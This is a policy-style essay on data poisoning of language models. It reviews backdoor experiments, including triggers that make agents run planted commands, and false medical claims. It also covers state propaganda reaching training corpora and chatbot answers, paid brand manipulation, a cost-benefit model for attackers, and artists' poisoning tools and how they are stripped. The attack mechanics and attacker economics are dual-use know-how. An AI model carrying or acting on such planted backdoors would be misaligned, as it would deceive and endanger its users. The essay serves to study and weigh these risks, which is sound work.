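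These experiments used far more than 250 poisoned documents, with about 500,000 in the corpus at 0.1%. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, but only with the rare trigger, the largest model and a single training run for each amount. The attack succeeded 0.8% of the time with about 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%) and 1.4% of the time with just 2,500. Since twenty times as much poison should not make the attack less effective, the difference is probably noise. The clean models never showed the backdoor behaviour, which suggests that a weak backdoor did survive, though 1.4% of roughly 1,000 test prompts is only about 14.

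Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar amount of poison reliably made a pretrained model produce gibberish but rarely made a finished agent produce a harmful command. Hu and colleagues did not test small amounts with the ordinary trigger, so their results don't show how much poison that more dangerous version needs.

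### False medical claims and hidden lessons

An attacker who wants to spread false information may not want a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training corpus, with fake medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical claims. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions, with no change in scores on standard language tests.

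The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that the larger models, with 4 billion weights, were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, and that the fake articles averaged 600 tokens. A share of 0.001% is therefore about 1,750 articles. Writing them would cost very little, since the researchers paid less than $100 for a chatbot to generate 50,000.

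Alber and colleagues measured how pretrained models completed medical phrases, without first fine-tuning them into assistants. Their result should therefore be compared with Graf and colleagues' figures from before fine-tuning, which might remove some of the effect. Post-training may also affect a false statement about a drug differently from a preference between two car makers, particularly if the post-training data never mentions the drug.

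The amount of genuine text about a subject probably also matters. In The Pile, most mentions of medical terms came from PubMed, a US government archive of research papers, although Common Crawl supplied a significant share. Terms related to depression and strokes were common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. There is much less genuine text about an obscure medicine, so an attacker might need fewer fake articles to change what a model says about it, but the experiments did not establish this.

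The supplement also sorts The Pile's sources by how easily an outsider could plant misinformation in them. It classes Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and several forums as vulnerable, and PubMed, court opinions and old books as stable. It classes Wikipedia as stable because of its volunteer moderators, but warns about well-timed edits. Some of the stable sources are freely available online, so a law could favour free access without pushing developers towards pages that anyone can edit.

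In all these experiments, the poison contained the behaviour or claim that the attacker wanted to plant, but Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that it doesn't have to. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They chose a secret prompt and answer, kept both out of the corpus, and added other texts computed to push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would.

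Models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights learned to associate the prompt with the secret answer when the poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The researchers checked whether the answer's tokens ranked among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which is a much easier test to pass than getting the model to produce them. The result was clearest for the largest model, where a clean model would have less than a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of doing as well.

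For now, this is not a practical way to poison the open web. An attacker would need to know how the target model splits text into tokens and to train a similar model first. The resulting texts are jumbles of words, and an ordinary quality filter rejected every one. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives post-training. But if someone managed to write such texts in fluent prose, a developer could search a corpus for the planted behaviour and find nothing.

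### Can 250 pages corrupt any model?

The figure of 250 documents spread widely, often without the conditions under which it was found. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), presents it as a key finding about poisoning in general, and its discussion of the result does not mention that the backdoor only produced gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, accepting that the result makes poisoning more plausible but not that 250 documents could teach a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) to steal data.

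Souly and colleagues also assumed that all 250 documents would get into the corpus at full length. The planted comments in Graf and colleagues' test averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for one of these documents. Nobody has shown whether a short comment would have as much effect as a long document. If the effect depends on how often the trigger appears in the training data, 250 comments might be enough, and the attacker would have to post about 6,300 to get that many into the corpus. If it depends on the total amount of gibberish, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to post about 210,000.

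Gibberish is also easier to catch than prose. Zhang and colleagues thought that perplexity filters might detect their gibberish documents, but that false beliefs and leaked instructions would probably get past most filters. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed almost all the gibberish but left most of the false claims. The attack with the best evidence for needing only a small, constant number of poisoned documents is therefore one of the easier ones to filter out.

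No one has yet shown that 250 poisoned documents can affect a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training, but it used about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as the 250 documents contain.

A fairer claim is that 250 long documents can plant a trigger that makes a pretrained model with up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish, if every one of them gets into the corpus. This is still bad news for developers, who might have hoped that the size of their corpora would protect them. But they can't infer from it how many pages it would take to change what a chatbot says about a war or a medicine.

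### Larger models and further training

Attacks differ in how they respond to larger models and to post-training. The table sets out the evidence for each.

| Planted behaviour | Largest model tested | In larger models | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion weights | Took about the same number of documents | Survived in models up to 7 billion weights |
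| Leaking private instructions | 7 billion | Stronger | Survived |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 7 billion | No clear trend | Disappeared |
| Running a planted command | 4 billion | Stronger | Survived |
| Switching language after a trigger | 6.9 billion | Only one size tested | Faded slowly |
| Preferences and false facts | 7 billion | No consistent trend | Mixed results |
| False medical claims | 4 billion | Unclear | Untested |
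| Secret answer from indirect poison | 1.4 billion | Stronger | Untested |

The mixed results for preferences come from two experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models with up to 7 billion weights, while Graf and colleagues found that they mostly faded, especially in the larger of their models. The two teams used different post-training data and different amounts of pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model on only about 14 tokens per weight, and they warn that their models were not fully trained. Graf and colleagues trained theirs on 40 tokens per weight, but their models were much smaller.

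Post-training may remove whatever it directly contradicts, which could explain the overall pattern. Safety training covers harmful requests, so it overwrites a backdoor that unlocks them, but it contains nothing about a strange trigger that leads to gibberish or a command. This explanation fits most of the table, but not the fading preferences in Graf and colleagues' study, since training a model to be helpful and safe presumably includes very little about Citroen and Renault.

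The growth with model size also calls for some caution, because Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones had less clean text per weight. A company that builds a larger model usually trains it on more text as well. If the number of poisoned documents stayed the same, the extra text might weaken the effect, or the model's larger size might offset the extra text, as seems to have happened with gibberish.

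None of these experiments used a frontier model. Commercial developers train on much more text, put their models through longer post-training and often add a midtraining stage on selected data, which Hu and colleagues left out. They expect the danger to be at least as great at that scale because the attacks became more successful with each increase in model size. But they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion weights, which is weak evidence for a forecast about much larger models.

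The companies that train frontier models could measure how much poison it takes to change one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their own large training runs, then check which ones remain at the end.

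## State propaganda in training data and chatbot answers

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the poison themselves. Governments also publish propaganda on the open web, and some of it has reached commercial models. The strongest evidence is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Nature article that combines six studies. Five deal mainly with China, where the state scripts some of the news, and the sixth covers 37 countries.

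### Chinese state media in training data

For the first study, the researchers collected news articles that China's Publicity Department had scripted and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. They then searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, for matching five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) overlapped substantially with these articles, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was almost a quarter.

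Only about 12% of these documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. A developer who excluded every state outlet would still collect most of this material. However, a match shows only that two texts share wording, and some of the pages may quote official statements to criticise them.

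Commercial developers might have filtered this material out. They don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. The researchers took 1,000 phrases typical of state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each, and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. The test was fairly lenient, since a completion counted if changing less than about 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website. Still, a model is unlikely to reproduce stock phrases from Chinese state media unless its training data included a good deal of this material.

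The audits date from 2023 and 2024, so Messing (2026), another of the researchers, repeated them on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These completed far more of the phrases, which Messing expected because larger and newer models memorise more. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. Messing instructed the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and counted a match anywhere in the reply. These changes should not affect comparisons between state-media and ordinary phrases within the same model, and the newer models still completed the state-media phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

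### From training text to answers

The third study is the only one that changed a model's training data and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news or general web pages. They compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

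After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Other state news pushed the answers in the same direction but less strongly, and general web text had the smallest effect. This suggests that some of the shift comes from training on more Chinese web text of any kind, since it contains recirculated state media. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the companion website, reports that the effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

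*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, gives the example of a model asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is. After training on state-coordinated documents, the model answered that China is a democracy.

They also warn that documents added late in training influence a model more than earlier ones. Llama 2 was trained on these articles in one concentrated batch at the end, whereas a commercial model's training data would have them scattered among billions of other pages. The experiment shows that state media can cause a model to favour a government, but not how much of the bias in a commercial model comes from this source.

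The fourth and fifth studies looked for the same effect in commercial models. If these models had learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine human raters compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of pairs about China, while the result for pairs about other subjects was no different from chance. Results were similar for questions from real users and for other commercial models.

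These audits show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't establish why. State media in the training data are one possible cause. People writing in Chinese may also be more favourable to their government, or more careful about criticising it, and a developer's post-training may work differently in Chinese.

In the last study, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. For countries with less press freedom, models portrayed those in power more favourably in the local language than in English. There was little difference where the press was freest. Messing repeated the study with newer models and 38 countries, and found a very strong correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourable slant. The researchers stress that this is still only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ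 from others in many ways, including how much people write online.

### Influence without a plan

None of this shows that China set out to influence AI models. Margaret Roberts, another of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's account that it isn't evidence that "governments control media systems with chatbots in mind". It also doesn't show that AI companies wanted to please those governments. State media aimed at Chinese readers are therefore biased data rather than deliberately poisoned data.

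The distinction may not last. Waight and colleagues, quoted in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026), argue that the ability to affect models gives political actors another reason to shape what is freely available online. A government that had ignored chatbots could now get more value from propaganda it already funds.

Free public access clearly mattered here, because CulturaX comes from pages that anyone can open. It is less clear that different data laws would have helped. A state publisher that wants an audience would presumably consent to training, and the many sites that repost its articles have little reason to object. Part of the bias also comes from missing text. If a government stops journalists from publishing criticism, developers can't crawl or license it under any data law.

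### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected deliberate poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy and automatically translate pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. The sites only republish articles from Russian outlets, such as the broadcaster RT and the news agency TASS, and posts from Telegram channels.

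A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argued that the network's most likely audience was software. The group, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". It counted 97 sites and estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year.

That estimate is based on ten randomly chosen sites, which published a total of 2,134 articles in 48 hours. One Serbian-language site published more than half of them, so a different sample could have given a very different estimate. The group thought its estimate was too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. One of these, the site aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in two days, more than all ten sampled sites combined.

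The evidence for grooming was indirect. The sites had broken layouts, unreliable scrolling and no search function, and hardly anyone read them. The US site received 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and the median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The network also appeared a few months after ChatGPT. This fits a network built for crawlers, but it also fits a cheap automated operation whose managers are paid for volume and don't care whether anyone reads the results. The American Sunlight Project itself listed two other possible motives: filling the web with pro-Russian material and making claims more believable through repetition. It noted that all three could be true at once. It did not examine a training corpus or test a model, so its evidence concerns the network's motive and doesn't show that any model trained on the material or retrieved it.

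NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the test used 15 false stories. The chatbots debunked them in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in another 18.2%.

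Sadeghi and Blachez had some evidence of what the network's operators intended, but it was weak because it came from one propagandist's boast. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although the word "infected" suggests that the models had absorbed the propaganda in training. Their figure is evidence about what chatbots told users, and probably about retrieval, but it can't show that anyone had poisoned the training data.

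### Data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation. A data void is a subject that few reliable pages cover, so a search turns up whatever else is there. On this view, chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because nobody else has written about the claim in question.

Researchers tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that journalists had debunked, and five concerned details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers put each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

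Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers did both, using the links to support the claim. Most of the other answers with links treated the claims with some caution, although about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". No answer to a general question linked to a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions, and conclude that data voids explain the pattern better.

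Their results are good evidence that ordinary users were unlikely to come across Pravda material at the time, but weaker evidence against grooming. An attacker's text should have most influence on subjects where it has least competition, whether a model learns it in training or finds it in a search, so links that appear only for obscure questions are consistent with both grooming and data voids. A network that reposts everything will also fill many data voids without targeting any. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but think such a campaign would focus more on niche subjects than Pravda does.

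The third problem is that links show only what a chatbot retrieved, not what it learned in training. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21 cases, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have relied on other pages, learned the claims in training or guessed. The researchers considered guessing unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they did not test the alternatives.

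They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full list, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) later published an informal retest in which none of the answers cited Pravda. UTS (2025) describes the test as anecdotal.

The choice of questions matters even more in an October 2026 test commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128.

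The answers counted as repeating a claim varied widely. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which, according to GDI, it had not. Mistral answered that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it could find no independent confirmation, which also counted as a repetition. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of the answers that repeated one, compared with 28% for Claude, or about 34% and about 20% of all 128 answers. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact.

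| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, from well-known claims to obscure ones | 5% supported the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated the claim; about 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

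To probe a known weakness, GDI picked the subjects on which a chatbot was most likely to fail, and it counted answers that Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted as support. The rise from 5% to 70% in 18 months therefore does not mean that chatbots became fourteen times worse. GDI's figure is also a poor guide to how often users get false answers in general.

GDI's evidence concerns retrieval, because the models searched the web. Claude's answer about Volnoye relied on reports from 19 July 2026, weeks before the test. Free access mattered because a chatbot can use a page only if its search system can read it, but that has little to do with laws on copying data for training. Even a model trained only on licensed books could repeat the claim about Volnoye if it searched the web and found nothing else.

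### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published more direct evidence about training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl as of November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later.

The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 had presumably finished most of their training before Common Crawl held many of these pages. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, and the network also used other languages and earlier web addresses. Even so, retrieval is a much more likely explanation for NewsGuard's results than training on Common Crawl.

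Models built since then could have been trained on far more of the network's articles. The site's robots.txt file allows crawlers, and its sitemap lists pages for them to copy, while many reputable news sites block AI crawlers altogether. This open access helped get the pages into the archive. A rule requiring consent would not have kept them out, but a developer that trained only on licensed text would have avoided the site unless it signed a contract with the network.

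It is unknown whether the 40,000 pages have changed any model. DFRLab's claim that they will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes beyond its evidence. Even if all of them had come from a single crawl of about two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it, and they would still have to pass the developer's filters. Removing near-copies should be especially effective against sites that publish the same article many times, though it may miss translations. DFRLab also relies on the 250-document result, which was about making a model produce gibberish, not changing its answers about a war.

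DFRLab gave the largest version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentences of older propaganda and checked whether the model could continue them. Its researchers could not test for Pravda articles directly because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles.

The results were mixed, but Llama 3.1 reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times during 2023. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, either from RT's site or from a copy elsewhere. It does not show that the model treats the claim as true, or would repeat it to a user after post-training.

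The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a website belonging to the Russian Doppelgänger campaign, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models usually memorise only a small part of their training data.

Common Crawl mostly missed the articles published by a Chinese operation called Glassbridge. The pages are open, but they load their articles through a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without the articles, just as it saves pages without their advertisements. It could read press releases that appeared on Glassbridge sites as plain text, and Llama 3.1 could almost reproduce one that promoted a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War. The operators probably weren't thinking about crawlers in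 either case.

Propaganda can also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, nearly half of them in the Russian edition. A sentence that cites a Pravda article may repeat its claim, although the link itself adds none of the article's text to a corpus. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain would still collect that sentence from Wikipedia, which developers tend to trust.

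### Two state-linked campaigns in August 2026

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that Israel was paying for a think tank designed to influence chatbots. The reports largely go back to Politico's discovery of a filing with the US Department of Justice. In it, Piro, an American marketing company, registered its work for the Israeli government, as agents of foreign governments must. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* credits Politico with spotting the filing first, and Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* also draws on Politico's reporting.

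The organisation is called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The Justice Department's register includes a copy of one of its articles, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), which reports that leading chatbots are biased against racial, ethnic and religious groups. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) counted more than 100 articles by the institute since 6 August, none with a named author. It also reported that Piro had received $900,000 from the Israeli government. A small notice on the institute's website discloses who is behind it.

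The evidence of intent to influence chatbots is stronger here than for the Pravda network, but still incomplete. Piro advertises "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" on its website, and its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, promoted the company's ability to influence chatbots on LinkedIn a month earlier. But AI does not appear in Piro's agreement with its client, and Rosenberg told Politico that the work was meant to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel.

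None of these reports shows that the institute's articles changed a chatbot's answers. The articles were only weeks old, so they are very unlikely to have reached a released model through pretraining. The headlines refer to AI search results, which would mean retrieval, but the reporting establishes only the campaign's apparent aim. Responsible Statecraft also writes that chatbots had been "successfully trained" on a separate set of pro-Israel websites, citing an investigation by the news site Drop Site, but does not explain how anyone ruled out search. The Hanover Institute's free, open website would help it with both training and search.

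In the other case, OpenAI said in a blog post that it had banned a group of accounts that it linked to a Russian influence operation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The users wrote social media posts with ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an Israel-based community of experts. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were genuine academic work under the wrong authors' names. The institute rejects the allegation that it isn't a legitimate think tank.

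In this case, the operation used the chatbot to write posts for human readers. OpenAI's findings, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes them, do not concern training, retrieval or public access to training data. Most of the posts reached few readers, although some of the operation's Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers.

Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta found the operators had tried to place fabricated research papers, with invented authors, on genuine academic hosting platforms. Brandt treats this as a way of borrowing credibility, and nobody has reported that the operators had AI models in mind. But academic PDFs were the second-largest source in the Dolma 3 training mix, so a fake paper on a free academic platform might enter a training corpus more easily than a post on a site already widely associated with the Kremlin.

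## Who gains from poisoning, and what the law does to them

Fake think tanks and unread news sites cost money, so whoever pays for them presumably expects something in return. Poisoning pays when

p × e × V > C + q × S.

Here p is the chance that enough planted content gets into a training corpus, and e is the chance that it then has the effect the attacker wants on the finished model. V is what that effect is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of planting the content, q is the chance of getting caught, and S is the penalty.

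Suppose a seller of pruning tools wants future chatbots to recommend its shears. All the values below are hypothetical.

| Term | Hypothetical value |
|---|---|
| p, chance of inclusion | 50% |
| e, chance of the wanted effect | 5% |
| V, extra profit if it works | $200,000 |
| C, cost of the pages | $3,000 |
| q, chance of getting caught | 2% |
| S, penalty | $50,000 |

The expected gain from poisoning is 0.5 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $5,000. The expected cost is $3,000 plus 2% of $50,000, or $4,000, so the expected profit is $1,000. Poisoning would become unprofitable if developers switched to licensed text and p fell from 50% to 30%, which would cut the expected gain to $3,000, or if q rose from 2% to 5%, which would raise the expected cost to $5,500.

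However, chatbots may also find the same pages when they search the web. If that is worth another $6,000 to the seller, the pages bring in $9,000 even when p is 30%. The seller would then publish them regardless of the law on training, and would pay nothing extra for any influence on a future model.

Real attackers don't know p or e and may badly overestimate them. A seller who has read that 250 documents can corrupt any model might pay for a campaign that has no chance of working.

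### What data law changes in the sum

Researchers have measured some of the quantities involved, but nobody has measured how a data law changes any of these terms, so the rest is inference.

| Term | Likely effect of a law favouring public data | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Rises if developers use more pages that strangers can write on | Survival of planted comments in one set of filters | That developers would otherwise use fewer such pages |
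| e | May fall if the law also brings in more clean text | Effects in models with up to 13 billion weights | That the same holds for commercial models |
| V | Rises if many developers train on the same pages | Common Crawl's share of several open corpora | That attackers value reaching several models at once |
| C | Hardly changes | Prices of lapsed domains | Cost of a whole campaign |
| q | Hardly changes, since these laws rarely ask who wrote a page | Nothing | That attackers mostly stay anonymous |
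| S | Does not change, since other laws set the penalties | Nothing | How courts would apply those laws |

The strongest case for an effect concerns p and V. A law that makes open pages the cheapest legal source of training data gives many developers a reason to use them, so one planted page could reach several companies' models. If each company licensed a different collection, the attacker would have to plant material in each one separately.

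Opt-outs can move p in either direction, depending on whether the attacker publishes on its own site or on other people's.

### Sellers who want a recommendation

Poisoning looks more attractive to governments than to sellers. A government that already pays for propaganda can make it easy to crawl at almost no extra cost, can wait years for a result, and has little to fear from a foreign court. A seller needs sales soon and usually has a business that a regulator can fine.

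Chinese companies openly sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing pages so that AI answers mention a brand. On China's consumer rights day in March 2026, an exposé revealed that some of these companies were inventing reviews and experts. A chatbot included one fictional smart bracelet in its list of recommended products. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation published three months later, found that the trade had carried on and that the exposé had made more people aware of it. Sellers now offered to improve "the accuracy of brand recognition" in leading models, a service they had previously described as influencing the models' answers.

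The buyers are often new or second-tier brands that cannot afford advertising on large platforms. Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for a Beijing industry association, told Beijing Youth Daily that makers of health products, cosmetics and similar goods are especially keen to buy, because their margins are high and their industry standards are loose. High margins raise V, and loose standards presumably lower q.

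To show that the service works, a GEO company asks a chatbot about a product before and after the campaign and checks whether the brand now appears. A change this quick almost certainly comes from retrieval. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told the newspaper that the two mechanisms should not be put "in the same basket".

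Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* conflates poisoning training data with manipulating the web pages that chatbots retrieve when they answer. The post quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. That is alarming, but 24 hours is far too short for the chatbots to have learned the ranking in training.

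The hot-dog ranking also had no competition. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly failed. A seller of pruning shears would probably find the job harder than the journalist did, because thousands of pages about pruning shears already exist.

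Sellers therefore have good reason to manipulate search results and weaker reason to poison training data. But their pages stay online, and crawlers collect them with everything else.

### When creators poison their own work

Artists and website owners may gain nothing when a model gives a false answer, but many of them want developers to leave their work alone. If the law lets developers use work without consent, or gives owners an opt-out that nobody enforces, owners may protect themselves by making their work harmful to train on.

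*Nightshade* (2023), which introduced a poisoning tool of the same name, describes a large imbalance of power between AI companies and content owners, and points out that small companies have no incentive to respect robots.txt. It argues that poisoned pictures would make unauthorised scraping costly and give developers a reason to ask first. *Self-Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (Yacura, 2024) adds that OpenAI's opt-out form for artists covered only future datasets, and suggests that tools like Nightshade may offer some peace of mind until the rules become stricter.

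Other laws leave gaps too. *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists copyright, contract and anti-hacking claims that a US site owner might bring against a scraper. But *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that anti-hacking and trespass claims usually work only against whoever did the scraping. An artist whose picture reached a developer through someone else's dataset would therefore usually have only a copyright claim against that developer.

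This is decent evidence of what some people say motivates them, but it doesn't show that the law caused them to act. Neither Yacura nor *Nightshade* compares countries with and without enforceable opt-outs. The timing also makes a causal link harder to show. *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) reports that people had downloaded Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze more than 8.8 million times by 18 June 2025. The first US rulings on training generative models came later that month, so those artists were reacting to what developers did and to legal uncertainty, not to court approval.

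Artists also had grievances that better opt-outs would not remove. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that artists felt they had lost their identity as well as income when anyone could generate pictures in their style. An artist who feels this way may object to the technology even if developers never train on their paintings again.

If the path is real, enforceable opt-outs would give creators less reason to poison data, but they would also help careful publishers withdraw their text from crawling. A regulator might therefore reduce protest poisoning while leaving propaganda as a larger share of the remaining text.

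Some owners might want a model to copy their work so that they can sue. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model reproduce a copyrighted text it was never trained on, and suggests that "copyright trolls", who sue mainly for money, might use it to fabricate evidence. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes a similar attack on image generators, in which the planted pictures don't closely resemble the protected work. Both are research demonstrations. A claimant caught doing this would presumably lose the case and might face a fraud claim, so q × S could be large.

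### Whether Glaze and Nightshade work

Glaze and Nightshade both come from a University of Chicago group led by Ben Zhao, and both change pictures in ways people barely notice. Glaze hides an artist's style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that it picks a different style, generates a version of the picture in that style, and then adjusts the original so that the features a model calculates from it move closer to those of that version. A model that trains on the result should learn the wrong style. Nightshade changes what a model learns words mean, so that it might, for example, draw cats when somebody asks for dogs.

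Early tests were encouraging, but a determined copyist can now get past both tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that simple processing, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with another model, could defeat the protection. When Glaze 2.0 came out, the researchers repeated part of their test on one cartoon-style artist's work and found that the new version left more visible marks but did not protect the work any better. One artist is a small sample, and they did not repeat their full user study.

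The most damaging result is in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025). Its program learns from publicly available examples what the tools' alterations look like, then finds and removes them. The University of Cambridge reports that the program detected pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. It works because the alterations follow patterns that recur from one picture to the next. Developers can also harden the model itself. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tests a sturdier image encoder against Nightshade.

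Zhao's group could change the patterns, and developers might not bother to scan billions of pictures. *Nightshade* relied on the cost of scanning as a deterrent. But once a developer has copied a picture, the artist can't update that copy, and the developer can run a newer removal program on it later.

If a developer detects a Nightshade picture and throws it away, the artist still gets what they wanted. The developer defeats the artist only by cleaning the picture and training on it, which may carry a legal risk. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team's reply to an earlier removal method, points to US liability for stripping copyright information from a work. It is doubtful whether an invisible pattern that names no author counts as such information.

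### Decoy pages and protest groups

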